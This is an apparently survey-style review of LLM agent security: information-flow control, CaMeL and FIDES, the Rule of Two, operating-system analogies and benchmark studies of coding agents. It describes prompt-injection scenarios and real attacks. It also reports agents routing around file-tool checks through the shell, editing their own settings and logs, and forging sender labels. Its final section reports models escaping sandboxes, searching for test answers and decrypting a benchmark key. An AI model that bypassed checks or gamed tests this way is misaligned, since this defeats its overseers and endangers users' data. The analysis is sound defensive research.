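In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value. If one line adds two numbers and another copies a third, the copy doesn't need the labels of the first two. A tracker can't separate values this way inside an LLM, because each token the model writes may depend on every token in its context. Searching the output for a secret key isn't enough, since the model could write the key backwards or spell it out in words. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the join of the labels of all its inputs.

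This is safe but very coarse. Once the key and the comments are both in the context, everything the model writes is labeled untrusted and secret, even an answer to an unrelated question from the developer. Any note the agent saves gets the same label and passes it on to the next session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Eventually every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

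One remedy is to work out which inputs influenced the response. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for a smaller set of messages sufficient for a similar response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests measuring how the agent's actions change when an input is removed or altered, or studying the model's internal workings. These are research directions, and an estimate that a secret had little influence is weaker than a guarantee that it had none.

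The other remedy is to allow exceptions. Declassification permits a specific disclosure of secret information, and endorsement lets someone treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The developer might declassify the version number in a private release plan so that the reply can mention it. She might also endorse a maintainer's signed comment as a source of instructions for testing the bug. The signature would prove who wrote the comment but not that its advice is safe, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that a signature never confer trust automatically.

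An attacker could exploit any exception, and somebody has to decide when to grant one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It combines endorsement with a planner that takes labels into account, so the agent needs to ask for approval less often, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

### CaMeL

The label of the context stays low if untrusted text never enters it. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the work between a privileged model that plans the task and never reads outside text, and a quarantined model that reads the outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a system with a programming language.

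*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For issue 745, the plan might be:

```
issue = read_issue(745)
reply = ask_quarantined("Draft a reply that summarises this", issue)
post_comment(745, reply)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line. It fetches the issue, passes the text to the quarantined model, and stores the answer as `reply`. The privileged model never receives the issue's text. The stranger can still ask for the API key, but the plan contains no step that opens the key file, and nothing the quarantined model writes can add one.

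The stranger can still influence the reply, and in other tasks an attacker could influence something more dangerous, such as the address the agent sends a document to. CaMeL therefore tags each value with metadata that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the arguments and their metadata and returns "allow" or "deny". If an attacker gets the quarantined model to extract the wrong email address, a policy can still block the agent from sending a confidential document there.

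*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally why the metadata is necessary. It analyses a plan that uses private notes to answer an email. Without labels, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes, and the plan then sends them. Labels prevent that leak, but they aren't enough for every plan if they follow only the data and ignore the plan's branches. For example, if a plan posts "yes" or "no" depending on a private value, the post reveals something about that value even though neither word is secret.

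The interpreter and the policies are part of the TCB, so their simplicity matters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make a plan hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a smaller language designed for security.

CaMeL's privileged model also has to write code for data it hasn't read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that plans worked reasonably well only after someone had documented the format of every tool's output. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output. Documenting a fixed set of tools takes a modest, one-time effort, but a graphical interface is harder to document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate such interfaces and leaves out the data-flow policies. Meng and colleagues note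 that an attacker can still change the interface so that a valid step in the plan has an effect the user didn't want.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual agent loop instead of planning the whole task in advance. It hides data only when that data would raise the label of the context. On issue 745 it might work as follows:

1. The developer's request enters the context, which has the label (T, L).
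2. The model calls the tool that reads the issue. The issue number is trusted, so FIDES shows it to the model. The comments are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in memory and shows only a variable name, such as `#read_issue_0`.
3. The model asks a quarantined model to draft a reply from that variable. FIDES stores the draft in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The model proposes a call that posts the second variable on issue 745.
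5. FIDES checks the policy and, if it passes, replaces the variable name with the text and makes the call.

The policy can now require that the choice of tool and the issue number come from a trusted source, while accepting untrusted text in the body as long as it contains nothing secret. This allows the legitimate reply but prevents the stranger from redirecting it to another issue.

Some tasks depend on what the text says, as when the developer wants a reply only if somebody has reported the bug in version 2.1. The main model could open the variable, but the comments would then make its whole context untrusted. FIDES can instead have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, with the output restricted to those two values. Because a single bit cannot hold an instruction, a policy may let the main model read the answer and continue, which is a limited form of endorsement. The stranger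 may still be able to choose the answer, so it would be unwise to let one bit authorise a payment. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because few of the test tasks needed it.

### What the guarantees cover

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls the agent made, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two states of the data have the same public parts. Explicit secrecy requires, for any two such states,

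$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

So changing only the secret data would not change the public results of the same calls. But the definition takes the sequence of calls as given. If the agent chooses its calls according to a secret, an observer can learn something from the choice, much as a reader can from the "yes" or "no" in the CaMeL example. The model also leaves out timing and message length. A stronger property called non-interference would prevent leaks through the choice of calls, but it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret.

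The guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are all trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a company's own tools but much less so for a stranger's MCP server, whose descriptions would enter the context with a trusted label.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. Hiding untrusted text in variables helps considerably, but the model could still choose to open a variable and follow instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count no successful injections against FIDES with policy checks. The benchmark recorded three, which they excluded for reasons such as the policy permitting the action or the attack only altering some text.

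The cost shows up in the percentage of tasks completed when nobody is attacking:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

If the four environments count equally, FIDES completes about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", but it looks large in these figures. Their description fits better with o1, an early reasoning model, which made fewer mistakes with variables and raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. With o1, FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent, but neither agent had policy checks switched on in that comparison. Current models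 are far more capable than either of these models and would probably lose less.

Even a better model couldn't complete every task under the policy, because some tasks conflict with it. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked most of these by design.

Papers also differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs in which CaMeL with policy checks blocked every attack, but task completion collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent used MiMo-v2.5. The choice of model and policies may explain some of the disagreement. The result without the checks is a good reason not to rely on CaMeL's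 two-model design alone.

The same reruns exposed a way around the design. One task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a different system, RANDORI, with no loss of completed tasks. It also finds that four separately designed systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, are left with the same few awkward cases. In one of these, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in an untrusted document, and a label can't establish whether the bill is genuine.

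### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tracking labels takes a lot of machinery, but simpler rules approximate it. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meng and colleagues point out that a browser agent has all three with just its ordinary tools for viewing and clicking. Under Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of the following in one session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

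These are flow rules with a single label for the whole session. The trifecta describes a session in which untrusted and secret data could mix and then reach the network, which is the (U, H) case from issue 745. The agent's tools and data sources determine the label before the agent starts, so nobody has to track data while it runs. A developer can apply the rule in a minute, and it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

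Because the Rule of Two is so simple, it forbids some safe runs and allows some unsafe ones. The agent on issue 745 breaks the rule as soon as it starts, even if it would never have opened the key file. An agent with untrusted input, external communication and no secrets satisfies the rule, but the stranger could still make it post abuse under the developer's name. The integrity policy of Costa and colleagues would block the post, since the decision to make it would come from untrusted text. The Rule of Two is still a sensible default for anyone who can't maintain labels and policies, and the developer can comply most easily by keeping the key off the machine where the agent runs.

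### Eleven attacks by principle

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks by the security principles they violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, TCB tamper resistance and "human weak link", the requirement to design for people's mistakes. The paper's summary table and its written accounts of the attacks disagree in three cases. In the version of the table below, "yes" means that the table and the account agree.

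| Attack | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Information flow | Human weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot exfiltration | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Devin exposed ports | yes | | | yes | |
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | account only | yes | | yes | |
| Amp command execution | | yes | | yes | |
| DeepSeek account takeover | | | yes | yes | |
| Terminal DiLLMa | | | yes | yes | |
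| ChatGPT Operator injection | | | | yes | table only |
| Devin secret leaks | yes | | | yes | |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | yes | account only | account only | yes | |
| Claude Code exfiltration | yes | | | yes | |
| AI ClickFix | yes | | | yes | yes |

The paper's table lists information flow for all eleven attacks and least privilege for six. Counting from the written accounts instead raises least privilege to seven attacks, complete mediation from three to four, and tamper resistance from two to three, and lowers the human weak link from two to one. The least-privilege discrepancy for the ChatGPT attack is new. The 2025 paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, which covers the same attacks, does not list least privilege in its account of that attack, so the later version seems to have added it to the account without updating the table.

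The eleven-out-of-eleven result is weaker support for information-flow control than it appears, partly because the paper applies the term broadly. The paper defines secure information flow as keeping sensitive data away from untrusted places, which is secrecy. But it counts the exposed ports in Devin, a coding agent, as a violation because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin, which is a matter of integrity. If that counts, nearly every indirect prompt injection violates information flow by definition. The sample is also too narrow to show how common each kind of failure is in practice. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the published work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and many of them are about stealing data.

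The less frequent entries are more useful to an engineer because they suggest specific repairs. Devin's tool for exposing network ports had far more authority than testing required. DeepSeek's chat service and the command-line tools in Terminal DiLLMa passed the model's output to a browser or terminal without checking it for active code. In the attack on Amp, the coding agent could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without approval. Both papers recommend preventing the agent from changing that file, which an ordinary file permission can do if the agent doesn't run as the file's owner.

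## Operating-system protections that agents have and lack

A file permission can protect Amp's settings because the operating system underneath the agent enforces it. Operating systems also keep logs that ordinary programs can't edit, limit how much memory a program may use, and prevent users from reading each other's data. Two groups have checked how many such protections agents have of their own. Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents, while Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared agents with a list of 116 textbook mechanisms. Both groups first had to match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system, and they chose different matches.

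### Four analogies

| Analogy | The model's role | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pirch and colleagues | An untrusted user | The harness, in the role of kernel |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | An untrusted process | The host operating system, isolation mechanisms, policy and reference monitor |
| The "LLM OS" idea | The kernel | The model |
| Li and colleagues | The processor | The harness, in the role of operating system |

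An operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email. Pirch and colleagues hold the harness to the same standard, so it must protect its resources even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. In this analogy, tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs and the context to memory. If the analogy holds, the agent on issue 745 can always leak the API key unless the harness keeps it away from the file, however well the model's developers train it. The analogy is weaker on identity. A kernel gives each user an account and checks requests against that account's permissions, but the model has no account and acts under the developer's. People also can't hold a model accountable as they could a human user.

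A hostile process can attack the kernel, for example by making system calls that the kernel's developers never expected. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base (TCB), and requires every interface the model can reach to withstand deliberate abuse. Tools and their outputs are also generally untrusted, except for any component that enforcement depends on. On this view, the same check stops a bad action whether it came from a planted comment, an error or a misaligned goal. The analogy with operating systems fails for permissions, because nobody can list an agent's permissions in advance, as the comparison with Android showed.

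Li and colleagues attribute the kernel analogy to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM OS" and to a position paper on the AIOS ecosystem, which compared the context to main memory and the tools to peripherals. AIOS itself is a system with a separate kernel that schedules resources for agents. The analogy suggests treating the context as scarce memory, and another system, MemGPT, manages it much like virtual memory. The analogy also describes many agents fairly accurately, because the model decides what runs next, as a kernel does. But it is a bad design to aim for in security terms, because it puts the model in the trusted computing base (TCB). The analogy fails because the model makes its decisions after reading text that strangers may have posted, and it can follow instructions in that text, whereas a kernel does not treat the contents of the files it opens as instructions to itself.

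Li and colleagues treat the model and its context as the processor and the harness as the operating system. Nobody expects a processor to identify which instructions are legitimate, so the software around it has to do that. Kernels run in ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode, and user programs run in ring 3. An agent has only one privilege level inside it, and the model's output runs with the user's full authority whether it follows a developer's request or a stranger's comment. Approval prompts and sandboxes reduce that authority at the agent's boundary, but they don't add a second level inside.

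The "ring 0" analogy predicts that agents lack many textbook operating-system protections, which can then be checked one by one. But it exaggerates the agent's privileges, because the agent is an ordinary program in ring 3 and the operating system's kernel still stops it from reading another user's private files. Unlike a processor, a model can also misread its instructions.

Three of these analogies suggest enforcing the policy outside the model, and only the kernel analogy suggests the opposite. The choice among the other three mostly affects what researchers look for. Pirch and colleagues looked for missing barriers around an untrusted user, while Li and colleagues looked for every mechanism in the textbook, including those that nobody has attacked yet.

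### Sixteen attacks on four agents

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by the following spring it had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Pirch and colleagues tested it alongside three similar agents, choosing the most popular GitHub project for each of four design styles. OpenClaw is the feature-rich original. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite in Rust, a memory-safe language, and runs many of its tools in sandboxes. Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines of code. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

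The attackers in the study had no access to the machine but knew the agent's source code and default settings. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was a "peer", meaning another person who could message the agent. The other five attacks used a malicious skill. Before each attack, the researchers restored a virtual machine to the same clean state. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded whether the forbidden effect occurred, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The model was Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download.

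| Kind of protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to tools (2 attacks) | 2 | 0, 1 not applicable | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills (5) | 5 | 3, 2 not applicable | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing of the host machine (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logging (2) | 2 | 1, 1 not applicable | 0, 1 not applicable | 2 |
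| Successful attacks out of 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Where an agent had it, nearly every attack on credentials, settings and the agent's own code failed, and small mistakes caused the two exceptions. Nanobot got its perfect score in that row with a sandbox that is off by default. The researchers turned it on because the project recommends it, but they ran OpenClaw with its default settings and no sandbox. IronClaw also did well partly because it has fewer features to attack.

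Two attacks worked on all four agents. A peer could read secrets that another user had told the agent, or make the agent message someone outside the conversation. All four agents put text from different tools into one context, and Pirch and colleagues found no attempt to isolate one tool's data from another's. They suggest giving each tool call its own small context with explicit inputs and outputs, much as an operating system gives each process its own memory.

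Ten of the 16 attacks failed against at least one agent. This supports the researchers' claim that developers could make real progress just by combining protections that different projects already have.

The choice of model matters more than it appears to in the main table. When the researchers ran OpenClaw on GPT-5.5 without rewriting the attacks, only five of the 16 succeeded. On IronClaw, the number fell only from seven to six. They argue that better-crafted text might have worked on GPT-5.5 too, which is plausible, but they didn't spend the money to test this. The main results are best read as measuring what each harness permits when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

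Pirch and colleagues also write that some agentic capabilities remain "insecure by design", but they never say which ones. They come closest when they discuss the no-execute bit and write that they know of no widely adopted equivalent for agents. If that is what they mean, the insecure capability is acting on text from outsiders in a context that also holds the user's instructions, and the remedy has to be labels and checks outside the model.

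### A map of 116 mechanisms

Li and colleagues call an agent an operating system if it meets three criteria:

- It shares the machine's processes, files, network connections and memory among several activities, such as the main task, background jobs and sub-agents (further agents that it starts to do part of the work).
- Those activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, namely its tools.
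- It keeps state, such as notes, settings and schedules, that outlasts a session and affects later ones.

A chatbot meets none of these criteria, and an agent that uses tools but remembers nothing meets only the second. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT meet all three. A web browser arguably does too, because it divides the machine among tabs, offers pages a fixed set of functions and stores cookies, so the criteria define an operating system only loosely. But browsers are also a good precedent for the argument, because their developers eventually built barriers between websites inside the browser.

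The researchers then took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, sorted them into 19 subsystems such as memory and networking, and looked for each one's counterpart in agents. They relied on product documentation, source code, published research and their own experiments. They left out the model and its context because these correspond to the processor.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
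|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works essentially as in an operating system | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | A limit on file paths that the shell ignores |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but behaves so differently that the usual reasoning fails | A log that the agent can rewrite |

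These four verdicts account for all 116 mechanisms. A fifth, "novel", is meant to mark problems without an operating-system analogue, but in the full table all nine of its entries also have one of the other verdicts (six missing, two mutated and one degraded). The label is also odd for some entries, such as privilege rings, which come straight from the textbook.

Most of the mechanisms that agents lack are protections. Agents lack all six mechanisms for resource accounting, nine of the 12 for files and five of the six for networking. Of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms, seven are ordinary functions and four are protections at the border between the agent and its host. One of these protections is hooks, code that the harness runs when the model requests a tool and that can block the call.

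The figure of 65 missing mechanisms, or 56%, is a rough measure of what agents lack. At least five of the 65 duplicate or overlap with another entry. For instance, the map lists a lack of error codes under both interrupts and reliability. Every mechanism also counts equally, so the lack of a debugger weighs as much as the lack of a privilege boundary. And a mechanism can count as missing even if the host provides it. An administrator can limit the memory of the container in which an agent runs, but the map still counts memory limits as missing because the agent can't divide that memory among its own tasks.

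The verdicts for 84 of the mechanisms are also analytic, meaning that Li and colleagues based them on documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement. They tested 25 mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16, led to a more precise description for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two. They calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. This is weak reassurance, because they chose which mechanisms to test and say that the selection isn't a sample.

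### Thirteen experiments on command-line agents

The experiments used Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model to test whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, the model chose what to do, usually in five runs per condition. This sample is so small that even when all five runs had the same outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 57%.

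| Property | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses to write outside the project in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Shell can write there in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in web tool checks for internal addresses | Yes | Has no such tool | Yes |
| Agent can change its own settings in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File tool notices that a file has changed since the agent read it | Yes | No | No |
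| Stopping a task by its ID ends the process | No, though it reports success | Yes | Has no stop tool |
| Sub-agents get their parent's permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sub-agent can convincingly forge a sender label | No | Yes | No |

The most important result, shown in the first two rows, is that each check belongs to one tool, so the agent can get the same effect with another. In all five runs with the real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through its shell, in four of them after its file tool had blocked the write. It did this to finish its task, without any attack.

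Bypass mode turns off the usual permission checks, so an unrestricted shell is expected there. In the stricter modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both worked. The unrestricted shell is most worrying in Gemini CLI, because its file tool still checks paths in bypass mode, which could lead users to think the agent can't access files outside the project.

Network access had the same weakness. A shell command could reach an internal server under all three agents, even where the built-in web tool checked the address. With the real model, Codex CLI did this in five of five runs, Gemini CLI in one and Claude Code in none. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from each harness's prompts and tools, although the researchers didn't isolate the cause.

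In several cases the model's behavior made up for a missing check. Two of the agents have file tools that will overwrite somebody else's recent edit, but the model preserved the edit in all 99 valid runs, mostly by rereading the file first. When the researchers asked the real model to read a secret belonging to another process, Gemini CLI masked it in all five runs, Codex CLI printed it every time, and Claude Code printed it in four of five. No harness enforced the masking, so it could disappear with a different prompt or model.

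Messages between agents have a similar problem. In an operating system, the kernel can identify which process sent a message. When a sub-agent finishes, the harness adds its report to the parent agent's context as text, with a text label naming the sender. Claude Code rewrites any imitation label inside the report, and Gemini CLI encodes the report so that an imitation can't be mistaken for a real label. Codex CLI leaves the report unchanged. None of the three authenticates the sender. Li and colleagues measured only the labels, so they don't know whether a forged one would change what the parent does.

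If the developer's agent assigned a sub-agent to read issue 745, the stranger's comment might therefore reach the parent under a more trustworthy name. Delegation wouldn't reduce the damage either, because sub-agents had exactly their parent's permissions in all 45 runs. Operating systems usually limit such damage by giving a helper process fewer privileges than the program that starts it.

The remaining experiments mostly confirmed that protections were missing. No agent offered a memory limit or a way to see a task's memory use, and web pages that the agents fetched stayed in the session record after the task ended. Claude Code starts a confined helper process whenever it reads a file, even plain text, so the helper isn't specifically a protection against risky file formats.

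### Logs, sessions, clocks, errors and tokens

Li and colleagues identify five problems for which no operating-system defence transfers directly, because each defence relies on something that agents lack.

The first gap is that the agent can edit its log. A kernel writes its audit trail where the audited program can't change it, but an agent's log is usually its transcript, an ordinary file that its tools can reach. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite theirs in bypass mode, while an unrelated filter on shell commands blocked Gemini CLI. Pirch and colleagues found that a peer could get three of the four agents they tested to tamper with their logs. If the stranger's comment told the agent to delete the evidence after posting the key, the developer might never learn what happened.

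An append-only log kept outside the agent would fix much of this, and host operating systems already support append-only files. Recording which input caused each action is harder, for the same reason that tracking labels through a model is hard.

Restored sessions are a related weakness. When a developer resumes an old session, the harness reloads the transcript without checking its integrity. All three agents loaded a forged record as a user message in every one of 24 runs. They ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked the format but not the origin. An attacker needs write access to the user's files, and Li and colleagues don't regard the behaviour as an exploit by itself. But an agent that has already followed an attacker's instructions has that access. A forged record would also undermine a system such as FIDES, which labels the user's messages as trusted. Resumed sessions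 didn't inherit their earlier permission mode, however, so a developer who once used bypass mode would not silently return to it.

An attacker can exploit persistent notes without forging anything. All three agents loaded text they had saved in one session as instructions in the next, and they loaded a note in the user's personal file in every project. Deleting the note left a copy in the transcript, so if the stranger on issue 745 persuades the agent to save a note, the developer has to clean up more than one file. Requiring approval before a note takes effect would help, as would recording where its text came from or confining it to the project in which it was written.

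The third problem is the lack of a trusted clock. Ordinary programs can read the system clock but can't set it, whereas an agent receives the date as text, in its prompt or from a tool. Li and colleagues first put a false date in a note and gave agents two tasks that depended on the date, one to renew a certificate and one involving a change freeze, a period when nobody may deploy new code. The false date changed no decision in 30 runs, because every agent had a shell and looked up the real date. When a tool then returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs where the tool returned the true time, they used the correct date, which confirms that they were relying on the tool.

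The threat from false dates is fairly narrow. Writing a false date in a comment on issue 745 probably wouldn't work, though 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. An attacker who controls a tool that reports the time could do more harm, such as making the agent publish details of a security bug before an agreed date. An agent without a shell would have no second source for the time. The harness could solve most of this problem by reading the machine's clock and checking deadlines itself.

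The fourth problem is how agents receive errors. A failed system call returns a code from a fixed list, while a failed tool call returns prose that the model reads to decide what to do next, so whoever writes the error message can suggest the next step. Li and colleagues propose error codes that the harness handles before anything reaches the model, with automatic retries only for actions that are safe to repeat. This can only be a partial solution for a coding agent, which needs the compiler's message to find out which line to fix. None of the thirteen experiments tested error messages, so the evidence for this problem comes from the general record of prompt injection.

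The fifth concerns tokens, which use computing time and cost money. An attacker who keeps an agent busy runs up its owner's bill, and Li and colleagues found no token budget in the agents they surveyed. Security checks can add to the bill, because the developer would also pay for reviewing any pointless actions an attacker provoked. Claude Code's automated monitor, itself a model, used roughly 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens for each action it reviewed, compared with about 6,000 for the equivalent in Codex CLI.

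A fixed budget would cap the loss, but an attacker could then use it up to stop the agent from working. This seems the least novel of the five problems, because quotas are an old idea and only the unit is new.

Li and colleagues would start by building trustworthy logs and transactions, which would let an agent undo a half-finished task. They say they ranked problems by how many missing or mutated mechanisms each one covers, but in their own tally these two problems cover 12 gaps and the three in the next group cover 40. The next group includes a privilege boundary inside the agent, so that a tool result or file can't authorise an action by itself. This boundary looks more urgent for issue 745, because even with a perfect log the developer could only find out how she lost her key after it had happened.

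### Defences judged by Anderson's criteria

Li and colleagues also grade existing defences by Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Spotlighting | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy | Partly | No | No |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
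| Information-flow control and dual-model designs | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ProbGuard | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a constraint language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the paper's text, defences in the model's input fail all three criteria, but its table gives two of these defences partial credit for always being invoked. The main division is still convincing, because an attacker's text can override a rule in the prompt but can't switch off a hook.

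The marks for the external defences are too generous if they describe deployed systems. The experiments showed that a hook on the file tool isn't always invoked when the shell can write the same file. A defence is also only as tamper-proof as its settings file, and all three agents could edit their own settings in bypass mode. Anderson used "verifiable" to mean that a monitor was small enough for complete analysis, while Li and colleagues use it to mean that somebody can check the policy in advance. A container gets full marks under their definition but would fail Anderson's, because it relies on the whole Linux kernel.

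A monitor that is itself a model is a harder case. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI by simulating breakdowns, such as an empty reply or a lost connection. Both monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations, after one to three minutes of retries. They also approved 44 of the 45 harmless actions they reviewed. But both read text that the agent wrote, and the Codex CLI monitor also reads tool output and stores its verdict in a file that the agent can edit. The researchers didn't try to trick either monitor into approving something harmful, and none of their experiments gives an attack success rate.

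For the developer with issue 745, a host sandbox that excludes the key file is probably the best of these options. It applies to the shell as well as the file tool, and all three command-line agents already offer one. But it encloses the whole agent, so the agent could still post the stranger's text under her name or save the stranger's note in the project folder.

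## Harmful actions without an outside attacker

In every version of issue 745 so far, a stranger has supplied the harmful instruction. But an agent can also publish an API key without anyone trying to make it do so. In July 2026, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's servers without an outsider directing them. A threat model normally starts from an adversary, so it is unclear how much of it applies without one.

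### Four causes of one leak

Suppose the developer's API key ends up in a public comment on issue 745. There are at least four possible causes:

- A planted instruction: the stranger's comment told the agent to post the key.
- A model error: the agent pasted the real configuration file, with the key in it, in place of a sample.
- Forbidden means to the assigned task: the developer asked for a test log and told the agent not to use the key. The test wouldn't run without it, so the agent used it anyway, and the log it posted shows the key.
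- A misaligned objective: training left the model with a goal that nobody intended, and publishing the key serves that goal.

The Linux threat model covers none of the four cases, because in each one the agent uses only the developer's own permissions. Least privilege still applies, since Saltzer and Schroeder also intended it to limit damage from accidents.

Classical security has several figures that resemble a misbehaving agent, and each comparison breaks down somewhere.

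| Figure | Closest cause | Usual defence | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile process, which may make any system call | Any of the four, at its worst | The kernel refuses whatever its user isn't allowed to do | The developer wants the agent to have most of her permissions |
| Careless user | Model error | Least privilege, backups | Many copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once |
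| Trojan horse, a useful program that secretly does something else | Misaligned objective | Code review, rules on information flow | No author wrote the goal, and reviewers can't read it in the code |
| Insider, who misuses legitimate access | Forbidden means | Divided duties, audits, the threat of dismissal | Nobody can dismiss a model in a way that deters it |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, uses three broader categories: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Model misbehaviour combines the last three causes above, although they don't all change in the same way as models improve. Anthropic observes that better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a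 benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic doesn't report how often these things happened.

### The confinement problem

Security researchers were already trying to contain untrustworthy programs in the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs a service that belongs to someone else and has to give it some private data. Even if the service can reach nothing else, it can injure the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, which at least leaves evidence in the form of wrong outputs, or it may leak the data to its owner, usually without a trace. The confinement problem is how to run any program at all so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. (A solution may stop the program from working. It only has to stop the leak.)

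Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the service can write to and another program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce, such as a bill whose amount encodes a message. Covert channels are not meant for communication. For instance, the service could slow the computer down in a pattern that another program measures. Researchers now use "covert channel" more broadly, to include the misuse of storage.

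The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson considered this quite impractical. His weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. A trusted program then has to block every channel it offers, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The customer has to determine what the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels or accept limited leakage.

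The agent on issue 745 is far from confined in Lampson's sense. It saves notes, whereas Lampson's confined program keeps no memory between calls. Its reply is also a legitimate channel that can carry hidden information. If the reply has 30 places where either of two words would do, the choice of words can carry 30 bits, and five such replies could carry a 128-bit key without spelling out any of it. To close that channel completely, the developer would have to choose the words herself.

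### The July 2026 incident

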